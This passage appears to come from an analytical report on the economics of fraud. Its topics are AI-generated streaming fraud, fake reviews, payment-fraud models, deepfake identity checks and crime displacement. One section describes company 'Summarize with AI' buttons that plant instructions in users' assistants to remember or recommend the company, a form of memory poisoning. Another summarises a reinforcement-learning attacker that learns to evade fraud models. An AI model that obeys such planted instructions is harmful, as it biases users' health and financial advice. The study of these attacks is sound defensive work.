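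Each account therefore earned about $3.18 a day, so a $10 monthly subscription would pay for itself in just over three days. Smith paid less per account because he used family plans. Between 2020 and 2023 he spent $1.3 million of his royalties on debit cards to pay for the accounts. In early 2024 he boasted that his music had earned $12 million since 2019. If both figures are right, the accounts cost him roughly a ninth of what he earned.

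An account can earn far more than it costs because royalties come from a pool of all subscribers' fees, and an account that plays songs all day earns a larger share of that pool than one that plays music for an hour a day. If a service instead divided each subscriber's fee among the artists that subscriber played, no account could generate more in royalties than its owner had paid. That would defeat Smith's scheme without any fraud detection, but it would also change what honest musicians earn.

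Smith's main expense was avoiding attention. "If we get too many streams on one song it comes down," he wrote in 2019. He needed a very large catalogue so that no song would look suspiciously popular, and from 2018 an AI music company supplied it. The contract called for 1,000 to 10,000 songs a month for $2,000 or 15 per cent of the revenue, whichever was more. By June 2019 two partners, one of them the head of that company, were each taking a tenth of the proceeds, and their combined share cost Smith more than the accounts did.

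Smith's accounts were much easier to spot than his songs. An account that plays 636 songs in a day must play one every two and a quarter minutes, day and night. In his emails, Smith worried about songs with too many plays, which suggests that the platforms watched songs more closely than listeners, at least in the early years.

A distributor warned Smith in March 2018 that one of his songs fitted the pattern of streaming abuse, and in October it told him that it planned to withdraw all his releases. A streaming platform accused him of such abuse in March 2019. In 2023 the body that collects songwriters' digital royalties in the United States stopped paying him. Smith denied everything each time, and he worked with at least two more distributors after the first one warned him. The scheme ran until 2024.

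In March 2026 Smith pleaded guilty to conspiracy to commit wire fraud and agreed to forfeit $8,091,843.64, less than the $10 million the indictment alleged (Help Net Security, *Fake AI songs streamed billions of times, netting fraudster $10 million*). On 6 October a judge sentenced him to 18 months in prison (US Department of Justice, *North Carolina Man Sentenced To 18 Months In Prison*, 2026). Prosecutors had wanted nearly four years. Cooke (2026), in *Music industry welcomes eighteen month prison sentence for streaming fraudster*, calls Smith's the first conviction of a streaming fraudster in the United States, and reports that an industry alliance had told the court of a "perceived lack of a legal risk".

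The alliance has a point. If one such fraudster in a hundred were punished as Smith was, the expected penalty for each would be about $81,000 and five or six days in prison, in return for millions of dollars. Convicting a second fraudster in that hundred would raise the expected penalty much more than giving Smith a longer sentence.

Deezer, a French streaming service, has since published figures on how much AI-generated music serves this kind of fraud. Its *AI-generated tracks now represent 44% of all new uploaded music* (2026) reports almost 75,000 such uploads a day in April. *AI music has surpassed 50% of new music uploads* (2026), also from Deezer, reports that by June they made up more than half of new uploads at their peak. AI-generated tracks accounted for only 1 to 3 per cent of plays, and Deezer judged 85 per cent of those plays in 2025 to be fraudulent. It pays nothing for plays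 it identifies as fraud, and in July it said it would also take down the AI tracks involved.

AI music does not appear to be behind most streaming fraud. Music In Africa's *Deezer ramps up fight against AI music fraud* reports that 8 per cent of all plays on Deezer were fraudulent. AI tracks account for between 0.85 and 2.55 percentage points of that, so at least two-thirds of the fraudulent plays were of other music. Deezer's numbers also depend on its own detectors, which it sells, and leave out any fraud the detectors miss. Some of the growth in uploads may come from honest hobbyists whom nobody listens to.

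Deezer's refusal to pay should remove the reason to commit the fraud there. But a fraudster can put the same song on many services at once, as Smith did, and needs only some of them to pay.

### Rules, removals and prices

Amazon marks a review as a "verified purchase" if the reviewer bought the product there. This has made fake reviews more expensive, since they need a real transaction and not just a 12-cent account, but it does not identify them. Among the products that He and colleagues followed, 98 per cent of the reviews that Amazon later deleted came from verified purchases, compared with 96 per cent of those it left up. The label may even help the sellers who can afford it, because shoppers trust it.

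Amazon's deletions were a better guide to fake reviews than the label. It eventually removed about 43 per cent of these products' reviews, and those had more photographs and longer texts than the rest, as one would expect if sellers had paid for convincing reviews. But half of the deleted reviews stayed up for more than 53 days, while half of the campaigns lasted six days or less, so the seller had usually benefited from a review before it disappeared. He et al. point out that Amazon did not seem to lower these products in its search results, which would have removed the longest-lasting gain.

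Platforms often report how many fake reviews or accounts they have removed. A larger total can mean better detection or more fakes, so it is little evidence of whether manipulation has become harder. The price of a fake is a better measure, though it also has to be interpreted carefully.

The US Federal Trade Commission brought its first case over paid Amazon reviews in February 2019, and the Facebook groups were thriving a year later. Since October 2024 a commission rule has banned buying and selling fake reviews, including paying for a review on condition that it is positive. Companies that knowingly break it risk penalties of more than $50,000 per violation. The Cambridge averages cover a year that fell mostly after the rule took effect, and a US verification still cost only 26 cents. The low price doesn't show that the rule failed, because a law that deters buyers reduces demand, which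 should make accounts cheaper. Only measures against suppliers should raise the price.

In April 2025 Britain became the first country in Europe to pass a law against SIM farms, but the Cambridge figures mostly predate any effect it may have had. Russia banned the registration of accounts on behalf of other people, and by September 2025 vendors had suspended sales of Russian verifications, but vendors in Russia went on selling numbers from other countries.

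Sellers on Amazon avoided the high price of convincing false identities in another way, by hiring real people to write reviews. Sellers in China accounted for 84 per cent of identifiable products, and most of those sellers would have been hard for an American regulator to reach in any case. The reviewers were in the United States, but each had written only a few dishonest paragraphs about a product such as a humidifier, so prosecutors are unlikely to spend much time on them.

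### Recommendations planted in AI assistants

Some companies go further by using their customers' identities without paying for them. Microsoft (2026) describes "Summarize with AI" buttons on company websites. Clicking one opens the visitor's own AI assistant with a request already filled in. The request asks for a summary of the page, and also tells the assistant to remember the company as a trusted source or to recommend it in future. Once stored in the assistant's memory, this instruction could influence its answers for months.

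Microsoft's researchers examined 60 days of links in email traffic and found 50 different requests of this kind from 31 companies, in fields including finance, health and law. All 31 were real businesses, and one sold security products. Several requests promoted health or financial sites, where a biased answer could do serious harm. Companies can add the buttons to their websites with free tools marketed as a way to "build presence in AI memory".

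In the condition above, n is one and a is zero. The assistant receives the request from a genuine user on their own account, so an identity check would find nothing wrong. But each success influences only one person. A recipe site might gain a few visits, while a supplier of business software might gain a contract worth more than thousands of fake reviews if the right manager clicked.

Anonymity matters much less here than it did to Smith, because a request to recommend a company has to name the company. The companies hid the request from visitors behind a helpful-looking button, but a real business that names itself in the request probably expects no punishment and may regard the trick as marketing. Clear rules from the makers of assistants might deter such businesses more easily than they would deter a fraudster, since a named business has customers and a reputation to lose.

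Microsoft did not measure whether any of this increased sales. It says the effect varied between assistants and over time, and that in several cases it could no longer reproduce behaviour others had reported in its own assistant, Copilot. As with the comments that malware authors write for AI analysts, the number of attempts is weak evidence that the method works, because the button is so easy to add. Counting links in emails also gives only a partial total, since most people would see such a button on a website, and firms also put promotional text for AI agents on ordinary pages.

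## Guardianship: payment fraud and identity checks

Few AI systems offer attackers a richer or quicker payoff than a bank's fraud model, because a thief who gets a payment past it can have goods or money within hours. In 2025 thieves took £703 million in Britain through unauthorised fraud, meaning payments that the account holder never approved, according to the *Annual Fraud Report 2026* (2026) from UK Finance, the banks' trade association. UK Finance says the industry stopped another £1.68 billion, or 70p of every £1 that thieves tried to take.

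That 70p combines the work of software, passcodes and staff, so it isn't the success rate of a model. A thief who retries a refused payment may also add to the total of "prevented" fraud each time.

### One stolen card, several barriers

Suppose a thief buys 1,000 stolen card numbers at £10 each and uses each one to order a £200 phone, which he can resell for £100. Only 400 of the cards still work. All the figures here are invented.

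| Barrier | Orders that survive | Thief's income | Profit after paying for the cards |
|---|---|---|---|
| Dead cards fail | 400 | £40,000 | £30,000 |
| The fraud model refuses 60 per cent | 160 | £16,000 | £6,000 |
| The bank asks for a passcode on half of the rest, and he has none | 80 | £8,000 | −£2,000 |
| The shop reviews the orders and cancels one in ten | 72 | £7,200 | −£2,800 |

On its own, the model misses 40 per cent of the fraud, so the thief makes a profit. Adding a passcode check that he faces only half the time turns that profit into a loss. If he learned to fool the model every time, 180 orders would get through and he would make £8,000, compared with £30,000 if the model were the only barrier.

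This assumes that the barriers work independently, but often they don't. European law normally requires "strong customer authentication", a second proof of identity such as a passcode sent to the customer's phone. But a payment company with a low fraud rate may skip it for remote payments of up to €500 that its own risk analysis rates as safe. A thief who could always get a low risk score would avoid the passcode, and probably the human review too, and all 400 orders would go through.

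The *2025 Report on Payment Fraud*, by the European Banking Authority (EBA) and the European Central Bank (ECB), covers the European Economic Area up to the end of 2024. Companies used the low-risk exemption for about 29 per cent of the remote card payments that they accepted without authentication. Fraud took 8 to 9 cents of every €100 spent under the exemption, against 3.3 cents for card payments of all kinds. The comparison is a little unfair because the second figure includes payments in shops, where fraud is harder. Still, the EBA and ECB suspect that fraudsters target payments likely to qualify for an exemption.

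Authentication seems to help. When both sides of a card payment were in the area, payments without authentication had twice the fraud rate of those with it. That gap may partly reflect which payments companies choose to exempt. Authenticated bank transfers had a higher fraud rate than unauthenticated ones, probably because banks authenticate the riskiest transfers. UK Finance reports that criminals in Britain now trick customers into revealing their passcodes, though they still have to do this one customer at a time. The average loss in a remote card fraud fell from £300 in 2016 to £132 in 2025, while the number of cases more than doubled to 3.2 million.

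Human reviewers add less protection than one might expect because they see only the few payments that the software finds most suspicious, as Lunghi, Molinghen and colleagues (2025) point out in *FRAUD-RLA*. A researcher who alters a photograph to fool a model tries to keep the change invisible to people, but a card thief's payment can look absurd to a person as long as its score keeps it out of the review queue.

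Only the cardholder can check every payment on the card, and she does it late. When she reports the fraud, her bank cancels the card, refunds her and often takes the money back from the shop, but by then the thief has the phone or whatever else he bought. Reversing the payment hurts him only if the money is still in the payment system, for example when he has posed as a shop and the payment company can freeze his payouts.

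Resale limits the card thief's profit. UK Finance describes one way around this, in which the thief advertises discounted goods on a fake social media profile, takes a real customer's money, and orders the item from a genuine shop with a stolen card. In the invented case, if he sold each phone this way for £180, the 72 surviving orders would bring in £12,960 and he would be back in profit.

Prosecution is the last safeguard, and it reaches few offenders. The specialist police unit that British banks pay for has secured 1,110 convictions since 2004, about fifty a year, while banks recorded 3.8 million cases of unauthorised fraud in 2025. Other police forces also convict fraudsters, and one gang can account for thousands of cases, so these figures don't give a probability of conviction. But they suggest that the typical card thief can ignore q·D, the expected punishment.

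### Testing cards and answering refusals

A buyer of stolen card numbers doesn't know which cards the owners have already cancelled. To find out, criminals run programs that try a tiny payment with each card, or save it at an online shop. Stripe, which processes payments for online businesses, says these card testers can then sell the working cards to people who make the large purchases. Some criminals work without a stolen list and use software to guess card numbers, expiry dates and security codes through online shops, a method Visa's *Biannual Threats Report* (2025) calls enumeration.

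Card testing is cheap for criminals partly because the shops pay for it. A shop owes a network fee on each transaction, and Stripe says that a flood of tests can bankrupt a small merchant within hours. At the peak of a wave of testing in 2022, Stripe's fraud software, Radar, blocked more than 20 million attempts a day. Stripe also capped how many requests its system would process in a short period, and these caps alone stopped nearly 40 million tests that year without judging individual payments.

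Card testing also helps detect fraud, because a burst of tiny payments reveals which card numbers criminals hold. Visa (2025) says it identifies accounts exposed by card testing and alerts their banks before anyone spends on them.

Fraudsters also learn from refusals. *TRIDENT-Seq* (2026), a study of payment histories, examined a cluster of 374 histories, most of which showed signs of evasion. The median gap between a refusal and the next attempt was 4.8 minutes, and the next attempt was nearly always at the same merchant. In histories well outside the cluster, the median gap was 22.8 hours. After one fraudster's first refusal, he tried a new card on the same device. After the second, he tried a new card and a new device on the same internet connection. The study inferred from the records that he was changing whatever he thought had given him away, and the sequence is hard to explain any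 other way. This fits the finding by Apruzzese's group that real attackers rely on simple tricks and don't compute gradients.

The same study describes a slower method, account warming, in which a fraudster builds a history of ordinary-looking activity before misusing the account. It works against models that assess a payment by how much it differs from the account's past activity.

### The wait for a label

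A fraud model learns from labelled examples, and most labels come from cardholders who complain. These labels can arrive weeks after the fraud because a cardholder may not look at her statement until then, whereas Gmail users can press "spam" as soon as they see a message.

Suppose a thief finds a kind of order that the model accepts, and places ten a day at £100 profit each. If cardholders take three weeks on average to complain, he will have made about £21,000 before the model has many examples to learn from. Retraining the model every hour instead of every night would shorten this delay by less than a day. When the bank refuses a payment, it may never find out whether it turned away a thief or an honest customer, because nobody reports a fraud that did not happen. Investment scams can take even longer to detect, as UK Finance says that victims can take years to realise what has happened.

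Stripe sped up retraining during the 2022 wave of card testing, from a day or two to within an hour. This helped because card testing is visible in payment traffic, so Stripe doesn't have to wait for a cardholder to report it. But card networks don't supply labels for card testing, so Stripe first had to find its own way to create them.

Lunghi and colleagues note that delay can hurt the attacker too. Because models change, a pattern that a fraudster paid to discover may stop working. He therefore has good reason to use it quickly, which makes it easier to spot.

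### Laboratory attacks on fraud models

Few researchers have attacked fraud models, according to *Adversarial Learning in Real-World Fraud Detection* (2023), a review of the field. Banks keep their data confidential, and academics can't try stolen cards on a live system. In the main earlier attacks, researchers assumed that the criminal had infected the victim's device with malware and could read past transactions to imitate them. That is far harder than buying a card number. It may also be getting rarer, since BioCatch and Nasdaq Verafin, which sell fraud-detection products and wrote a foreword to UK Finance's report, say that malware fraud has declined.

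Lunghi and colleagues simulated an attacker that doesn't use malware. It knows a few fixed facts about each card and chooses details such as the amount, but can't see the history that the bank also uses. It learns by reinforcement learning, or trial and error with a reward, earning one point for each payment that the model accepts. The researchers tested it against a random forest (many decision trees that vote) and a neural network, each paired with a simple rule that rejected extreme values.

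| Data and model | Ordinary fraud the model misses | Attacker's success over first 300 tries | Over first 4,000 tries |
|---|---|---|---|
| Synthetic payments, random forest | 18% | 24% | 28% |
| Synthetic payments, neural network | 19% | 80% | 97% |
| Real payments from 2013, random forest | 9% | 46% | 64% |
| Real payments from 2013, neural network | 10% | 88% | 96% |

In the synthetic rows, the attacker knew nothing about the customer's or the shop's history. In the other rows, the researchers hid half of the payment's features from the attacker and kept another quarter fixed.

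The two models look equally good on ordinary fraud (second column), but the neural network is much worse against an attacker who adapts. On the synthetic data, he reaches an 80 per cent success rate in his first 300 tries, with only about 60 failures. At £10 a card, those failures cost him about £600. Against the random forest, he fails 2,880 times in 4,000 tries and hardly improves.

The success rates are probably too high for the real world. The attacker's reward is the same for a £5 payment as for a £500 one, so he may learn to make payments that pass but aren't worth much. The simulation also leaves out authentication and any record linking his attempts. A fraudster who behaved like the one in *TRIDENT-Seq*, using the same device or internet connection for each try, would look suspicious long before he tried his 300th card. The researchers also did not retrain the model during the attack.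 Their result is good evidence about which model to choose, but it only weakly supports the idea that a criminal could profit from attacking either.

### What the payment companies claim

Payment companies publish impressive detection figures, most of which outsiders cannot check. Stripe says that a new model trained on tens of billions of transactions raised its detection of card testing on large businesses by 64 per cent. The Cognitive Revolution's interview page, *Stripe's Payments Foundation Model*, gives the same improvement as a rise from 59 to 97 per cent. The second version is more informative because it shows that the share of attacks missed fell from 41 per cent to 3. Neither version includes attacks that Stripe never recognised.

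In 2026 Bakouch, in *Expanding Stripe Radar to protect more of your business*, reported that models customised for particular businesses were catching at least 15 per cent more fraud without an increase in false alarms. He also reported a 71 per cent fall in "suspected fraud" over five months at businesses that accept four other payment services, such as PayPal and Klarna. That figure depends on Stripe's own judgement of which payments are suspect.

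Visa's figures are a little stronger because they show losses falling as well as more attacks being blocked. According to Visa's *Spring 2026 Biannual Threats Report* (2026), the company blocked 13 per cent more enumeration attacks over six months. Help Net Security's *The new economics of fraud* cites the same report as saying that enumeration losses fell by 16 per cent in the second half of 2025, compared with a year earlier. The count of blocked attacks, like a count of deleted reviews, proves little by itself, but the fall in losses at the same time suggests that the defence improved.

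Industry-wide, progress has been slower. British card fraud fell from 8.4p per £100 spent in 2016 to 5.7p in 2025, the lowest in the ten years that UK Finance lists, but the number of cases reached a record high. Authorised fraud, in which a criminal persuades the account holder to make the payment, rose by 19 per cent to £576 million. Models that look for impostors do little to stop this kind of fraud because the real customer is paying.

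### When the face check stands alone

Remote identity checks lack most of these barriers. The applicant photographs a passport and their own face, and a model decides whether the document is genuine and the faces match. If the model wrongly accepts an impostor, a passcode may not stop him, because he supplies the phone number himself, and passing a text-message check costs pennies on most platforms. The passport's owner may not complain either, because she receives no statements for an account she doesn't know exists.

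In the Chinese tax fraud that Raff's group reviewed, criminals used deepfakes, computer-generated imitations of real people's faces, to get past face checks, and their false invoices brought in $77 million. Fooling a card-fraud model once yields one order, but getting past a face check gave these criminals access they could keep using. That return justifies a lot of work on each attempt, which is Herley's condition for targeted attacks. Raff and colleagues suggested fingerprints or in-person registration as remedies, but these inconvenience honest taxpayers, and avoiding that inconvenience is usually the reason for checking faces remotely.

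Companies that sell fraud prevention say the method is now common. In the foreword to UK Finance's report, BioCatch and Nasdaq Verafin describe criminals using deepfakes to open accounts, and "selfie injections", in which the fraudster feeds a prepared image into the check in place of the live camera picture. Bakouch says that criminals use generative AI to make identities, documents and websites good enough to pass many platforms' verification, but neither Bakouch nor the two companies give any figures.

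UK Finance's own data suggest the opposite, at least for cards. Cases in which a criminal applied for a card in someone else's name fell by 13 per cent in 2025, to 21,141, and losses fell by 17 per cent, to £16.1 million. These figures should have risen if deepfakes had made impersonation easy, but they would miss two uses of a false identity. An account opened to receive stolen money causes a loss at the victim's bank, which records it as some other kind of fraud. If an account is in the name of an invented person, there is no victim to complain, and the bank may write off the loss as an ordinary bad debt. BioCatch saw reports of money-mule activity rise by 16 per cent, though many mules are real people using their own accounts.

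Criminals are trying deepfakes, but how often they succeed is unknown. A bank could find out by asking a random sample of new customers to visit a branch, which is the kind of random recheck that Raff and colleagues recommend. The bank would need to follow up with customers who don't come, because the impostors will be among them.

### Who counts as a guardian online

Mabunda (2024), in *Applying the Routine Activities Theory to Cybercrime*, argues that a guardian against technical attacks must be a machine, because the offence takes place inside a network and the methods change too fast for people to keep up. She objects to criminologists' reluctance to call software a guardian. She also separates guardianship from target hardening, which makes the target itself harder to attack, as a better lock does for a house. A fraud model partly does both, since it blocks payments and also detects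 signs of fraud that are shared with other businesses. When Radar catches a stolen card at one business, Stripe flags the device and internet address at all the others it serves.

Mabunda describes two further roles, managers and handlers. The criminologist John Eck called anyone who looks after a place, such as a receptionist or a homeowner, its manager. Stripe is in effect the manager of many small shops that could never watch for card testing themselves. Handlers are people, such as parents and teachers, whose ties to a potential offender hold him back. British banks use handlers through a schools programme that has warned more than 33,000 pupils against becoming money mules. Since stolen transfers are hard to spend without mules, the programme may protect a bank more than a slightly better fraud model would.

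People also notice things that payment records don't contain. In April 2025 two customers who had paid a roofing company £16,000 returned to their bank for another £15,000. The roofers had followed them in a van and were waiting outside. A staff member called the police, who arrested the two men in the van. Staff in bank branches and post offices made 12,034 such calls in 2025, and UK Finance credits the calls with saving £58.8 million, or nearly £4,900 each.

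A guardian might also deter intruders by announcing itself. Maimon, Alper and colleagues (2014), in *Restrictive Deterrent Effects of a Warning Banner in an Attacked Computer System*, tested this by showing a warning banner on some of the computers they had set up for intruders to break into, 86 in one experiment and 502 in another. The banner did not make intruders leave at once or come back less often, but it did shorten their visits. The Crime and Justice Research Alliance's summary, *David Maimon*, reports that the effect was weaker on computers with a lot of bandwidth, which are presumably more useful to steal. It also reports that in a follow-up, the banner had no significant effect on whether intruders explored the system or changed file permissions.

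A warning therefore seems to make some intruders hurry without deterring them. That would reduce losses when the damage grows with time, as when someone runs a stolen computer for weeks, but hardly at all when the crime is a single payment. According to START, a research consortium at his university, Maimon did not expect the finding to apply to banks and governments, because they attract more sophisticated intruders.

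### Who pays when the guard fails

Guarding against fraud costs money and annoys honest customers, so the party that bears the loss has the most reason to do it. European rules deliberately use this incentive. A payment company that uses an exemption to skip authentication is liable if the payment was unauthorised, so it gains from the exemption only if its risk model is good enough.

But authentication can also shift the loss onto customers. In 2024, customers bore about 38 per cent of fraud losses on cards and about 85 per cent on bank transfers. The EBA and ECB suggest that one reason may be that banks tend to treat every authenticated transfer as authorised by the customer, even when a criminal tricked the customer into making it. A bank that can show the customer entered the passcode has less reason to investigate further.

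In Ireland, payment companies bore more than 80 per cent of card losses, while in Slovakia, Slovenia, Hungary and Lithuania customers often bore more than 70 per cent. Comparing fraud rates between such countries would be a poor test of whether liability reduces fraud, because national payment habits and reporting practices also differ.

Britain offers a better test, though the result is not yet clear. Since late 2024 its banks have had to reimburse most victims of authorised fraud, and in the first year they repaid 88 per cent of the losses that the rules cover. Losses still rose in 2025. Some of the rise probably comes from older scams, since victims often discover investment and romance scams long after the first payment. More encouragingly, losses fell to £139 million for scams that divert a payment meant for somebody genuine, which a bank can often catch by checking that the payee's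 name matches the account. Losses rose by 35 per cent, to £437 million, for scams in which the customer means to pay the criminal for a supposed investment or romance, and a bank can do little about these except warn the customer.

Making a party liable should therefore work best when that party can also see the fraud and stop it. UK Finance says that 66 per cent of authorised fraud starts online, and wants technology companies to share the cost. Banks would benefit financially from this, but the argument is sound because a platform can reject a fraudulent advertisement before anyone sees it. In a trial where UK Finance shared its intelligence with one large platform, the platform detected 30 per cent more fraudulent advertisements.

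## Displacement: what attackers do when a target is hardened

FStech's *UK fraud losses rise to £1.28bn despite reforms* reports that British losses to unauthorised payment fraud fell by 5 per cent in 2025, while losses to authorised fraud rose by 19 per cent. Thieves may have switched methods, but these figures alone don't show that they did. If thieves always switched, a company that hardened its own system would only send its attackers to someone else.

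Criminologists call this displacement, and they classify it by what changes after a measure blocks an offender:

| What changes | Burglary | Attack on an AI system |
|---|---|---|
| Place | Another district | The same service in another country |
| Time | A night without a patrol | Hours when no analyst is on duty |
| Target | The house without new locks | A rival's chatbot |
| Method | The front door, not the back | A stolen password, not a disguised input |
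| Offence | Shoplifting | Tricking a customer directly |
| Offender | Another burglar takes over | Another gang buys the same tool |

Displacement isn't always a failure, since a burglar who turns to shoplifting probably does less harm than before. Crime can also fall among targets that a measure doesn't protect, an effect known as diffusion of benefits. This happens when offenders overestimate the measure's reach, or when finding an unprotected target is no longer worth the effort.

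### The next-best option

Suppose a thief works full time getting shops' AI assistants to replace goods that he falsely reports as lost. After costs, he earns £5,000 a month at shop A. He could earn £4,000 at shop B, or £2,000 at a warehouse job. Shop A then adds a check that cuts his profit there to £1,000.

He moves to shop B, which costs him only £1,000 a month. But if shop B had been worth only £1,500 to him, he would have taken the warehouse job and the attacks would have ended. The thief's determination and the quality of shop A's check are the same in both cases, and only the value of his next-best option differs. Even if a determined attacker can always find another way, he has no reason to use it unless it pays better than stopping.

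If shop B improves its assistant a month after the attacker arrives and cuts his profit to £1,500, he gives up. Shop B's check will seem far more effective than shop A's, though neither would have stopped him on its own.

A thief who knew about both shops chose A because it paid better, so moving to B leaves him worse off. The move can still increase the victims' losses. If he resold A's goods at 80 per cent of their value but can get only 40 per cent for B's, making £5,000 a month cost shop A at least £6,250, and making £4,000 a month will cost shop B at least £10,000.

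Real offenders know less about their options than this thief does. In interviews that Bennett and Wright published in 1984, only 43 per cent of burglars said they would look for another opportunity if something stopped them. Some took being stopped as a sign of bad luck and committed no more crimes that day.

### When attackers cannot tell who is protected

The earlier voucher case shows how one shop's protection can help another. The attacker made $53,000 by sending his message five million times to many shops' assistants. Suppose some shops block the message and he can't tell which. His income falls in proportion to the share of protected shops, but his costs stay the same. Once 53 per cent block the message, he makes a loss and stops, and the other 47 per cent are safe without having done anything.

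If an attacker can see which shops are protected, he skips those shops and saves the cost of trying them. Assuming every shop allows the same number of attempts, the attack then stays profitable until about 71 per cent of shops have blocked it. Hidden protection therefore helps other shops more, although each shop would rather advertise its own protection so that the attacker goes elsewhere.

Tilley and colleagues suspect that burglary has a similar tipping point, after which burglars stop looking for easy houses because they no longer expect to find any. They cite preliminary evidence from projects against repeat burglary, which began to work when 20 per cent of eligible households had better security and prevented all repeat burglaries at 80 per cent. Diffusion might also explain part of the 28 per cent fall in burglaries without forced entry in England and Wales, since better locks would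 not have stopped those directly.

### What the reviews counted

Guerette and Bowers (2009) reviewed more than 200 evaluations of situational crime prevention and found 102 that had looked for displacement or diffusion, with 574 separate tests among them. According to the Center for Problem-Oriented Policing, two reviewers independently checked each test and found signs of displacement in 26 per cent and of diffusion in 27 per cent. In the 13 studies with enough data to compare sizes, displacement was on average smaller than the gain from the measure.

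The Center advises treating these percentages as a general guide. Many of the studies had weak designs, a few gave no data to support their findings, and most did not allow a comparison between crimes displaced and crimes prevented.

The average also covers several forms of displacement, and the differences between them matter for AI. Most researchers looked for crime moving to nearby streets, and found it in 23 per cent of tests. Only 14 per cent of all tests looked for a change of target, but a third of those found one. Only 5 per cent looked for a change of time, and 36 per cent of those found one. Researchers may have tested for these forms mainly where they already suspected them, which would inflate the rates. There were only 49 tests for a change of method, and Guerette and Bowers thought most of them too poorly designed to be reliable. Attackers are most likely to respond to a hardened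 AI system by changing target or method, so the most reassuring finding, the low rate of movement to nearby streets, is the least relevant to AI.

Later reviews pooled the results statistically and found diffusion at least as likely as displacement, including in randomised trials. *Displacement of crime and diffusion of crime control benefits*, a review of 43 studies of larger areas, also found that displacement was uncommon. Several of these reviews include some of the same studies, so their findings are not independent confirmations.

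The few researchers who asked offenders why they did not move elsewhere were mostly given geographic reasons. After a crackdown in one London park, street prostitutes said the alternative area was too far away. In another study, drug dealers and prostitutes feared working in areas that other offenders controlled. An attacker who switches websites faces neither obstacle, so displacement should be easier online than these reviews suggest.

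### Older cars and new immobilisers

Car theft provides better measurements of a change of target. Steering locks on new cars had already moved thieves to older ones. *The Engine Immobilizer* (van Ours and Vollaard, 2013) studied the effects of a much stronger device, which prevents hot-wiring by blocking a car's electrical circuits unless the key is in the ignition. The European Union required an immobiliser in every new car from October 1998, and the share of new Dutch cars that had one rose from about 20 per cent in 1994 to 100 per cent in 1998.

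The rule applied to cars by year of manufacture, regardless of their risk of theft, so comparing cars made before and after it took effect comes close to an experiment. Van Ours and Vollaard followed thefts of 24 models in the Netherlands from 1995 to 2008 and controlled for differences between models, ages and calendar years.

An earlier version of *The engine immobiliser* (2016) found that a standard immobiliser cut a car's risk of theft by 72 per cent. Thieves stole unprotected cars about 26 per cent more often once protected ones were on the market, though this estimate is imprecise. Subtracting the second figure from the first gives a net fall of 46 per cent, but this is rough because the two percentages apply to different cars and the share of unprotected cars shrank every year. The published version puts the net fall at 40 per cent and estimates that preventing one theft meant fitting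 immobilisers to 34 cars at €50 each, or €1,700 in all.

Passers-by can't see an immobiliser, but Dutch number plates show roughly when a car was made, so thieves could pick out most of the unprotected cars. The last cars made without the device were exceptions because they looked much like the protected ones. Thieves stole these less often than slightly older cars, which may be a small diffusion of benefits.

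Thieves also changed their methods, taking keys from showrooms, restaurant jackets and owners' homes, or hauling cars away on flatbed trucks. About ten years after the device appeared, some learned to reprogram a car's electronics. These methods all took more effort, skill or risk than hot-wiring. Motorcycle theft fell throughout the period, so few car thieves seem to have switched to motorcycles.

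### Cards, passcodes and persuasion

Payment fraud is often said to have moved twice as defences improved. Chips made copied cards hard to use in shops, so thieves spent stolen card numbers online, where no machine reads the chip. Then passcodes made online spending harder, and criminals began tricking customers into sending them money. Payment Expert's *UK Finance* (2026) describes the latest British figures as a move from technical attacks to targeting people directly.

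The result of the earlier move is still visible. Business Quarter's *UK card fraud losses rise to £594.9m* (2026) reports that purchases made without presenting the card accounted for £423.5 million, or 71 per cent, of British card fraud losses in 2025. These losses rose by £11 million that year, while losses from identity fraud on cards fell by £7.5 million.

The move from stolen cards to persuasion is harder to establish. Business Quarter's *UK payment fraud losses reach £659.5m* (2026) provides the figures for early 2026, and the changes in pounds are calculated from the published percentages.

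| Period | Unauthorised losses | Change on a year earlier | Authorised losses | Change on a year earlier |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2025 | £703m | About −£37m | £576m | About +£92m |
| First half of 2026 | £343.5m | About −£7m | £316m | About +£57m |

If the entire fall in unauthorised fraud losses had shifted to authorised fraud, it would explain about 40 per cent of the rise in authorised losses in 2025 and only an eighth of the rise in early 2026. Displacement could still be larger, because unauthorised losses might have risen steeply without passcodes and better fraud models, and nobody can observe what thieves would otherwise have taken.

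Other details count against the idea that card thieves simply switched to persuading victims to send money. City AM's *Fraud losses surge as scammers use AI to manipulate victims* gives authorised losses of £583.2 million for 2021, slightly more than in 2025. Losses fell in between, which would be surprising if steadily better card security had been pushing criminals towards persuasion. Investment scams also account for about £63 million of the £92 million rise in 2025. Persuading somebody to invest can take weeks of conversation, and a person who buys card numbers in bulk and resells phones may not have the skills or patience for it. Some of the growth probably came from new offenders, or from scammers who were never card thieves.

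Unauthorised fraud may also have changed. In the first half of 2026 the number of cases fell by 17 per cent, to 1.64 million, but losses fell by only 2 per cent, so the average loss per case rose from about £177 to £209. UK Finance (2026) counts each defrauded card or account as a case, so this is not the average loss per person. Thieves may have gone for larger sums, or banks may have become better at stopping small thefts.

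In the European figures for 2024, authentication was associated with less fraud on cards but not on bank transfers. This is consistent with criminals tricking customers into approving transfers, but here too, a comparison within one year can't show that anyone moved from cards to transfers.

### Taking down websites that sell attacks

Researchers can observe displacement more directly in the market for denial-of-service attacks, which flood a target with traffic until its connection fails. Websites called booters sell these attacks for about $10 to $20 a month, often to young gamers who want to knock an opponent offline. Many of the attacks bounce traffic off badly configured computers, so researchers can count those attacks by running decoys that look like such computers.

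In *Booting the Booters*, Collier, Thomas and colleagues combined five years of such records with the running totals that booters display to impress customers. They modelled the weekly number of attacks from June 2016 to April 2019, allowing for growth and school holidays, and looked for periods when attacks fell well below the prediction.

| Event | Fall in attacks | Duration |
|---|---|---|
| HackForums, a large hacking forum, closes its booter section, October 2016 | 30% | 13 weeks |
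| Sentencing over the booter vDOS, December 2017 | 24% | 3 weeks |
| Police take down the booter Webstresser, April 2018 | 21% | 3 weeks |
| Sentencing over the Mirai botnet, October 2018 | 40% | 8 weeks |
| The FBI seizes 15 booter addresses and announces three arrests, December 2018 | 32% | 10 weeks |

Because Collier and colleagues started from the dips and then matched them to events, the table leaves out police actions and court cases that had no visible effect. They found no consistent effect from publicised court cases in general. But differences between countries support a causal link. The Webstresser takedown, for example, reduced attacks in the United States and much of Europe, while attacks on the Netherlands more than doubled, probably in revenge against the Dutch police, who had led it.

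The FBI operation closed two of the three largest booters, and the third took about 60 per cent of the recovering market. Growth resumed in March 2019, when one of the closed booters returned under a similar name. Collier and colleagues also believe that some booters switched to sending traffic directly from infected computers. *DDoS Hide & Seek* (Kopp, Santanna and colleagues, 2019) examined the same operation using five months of internet traffic. It also found only a temporary fall, and that one booter soon returned at a new address.

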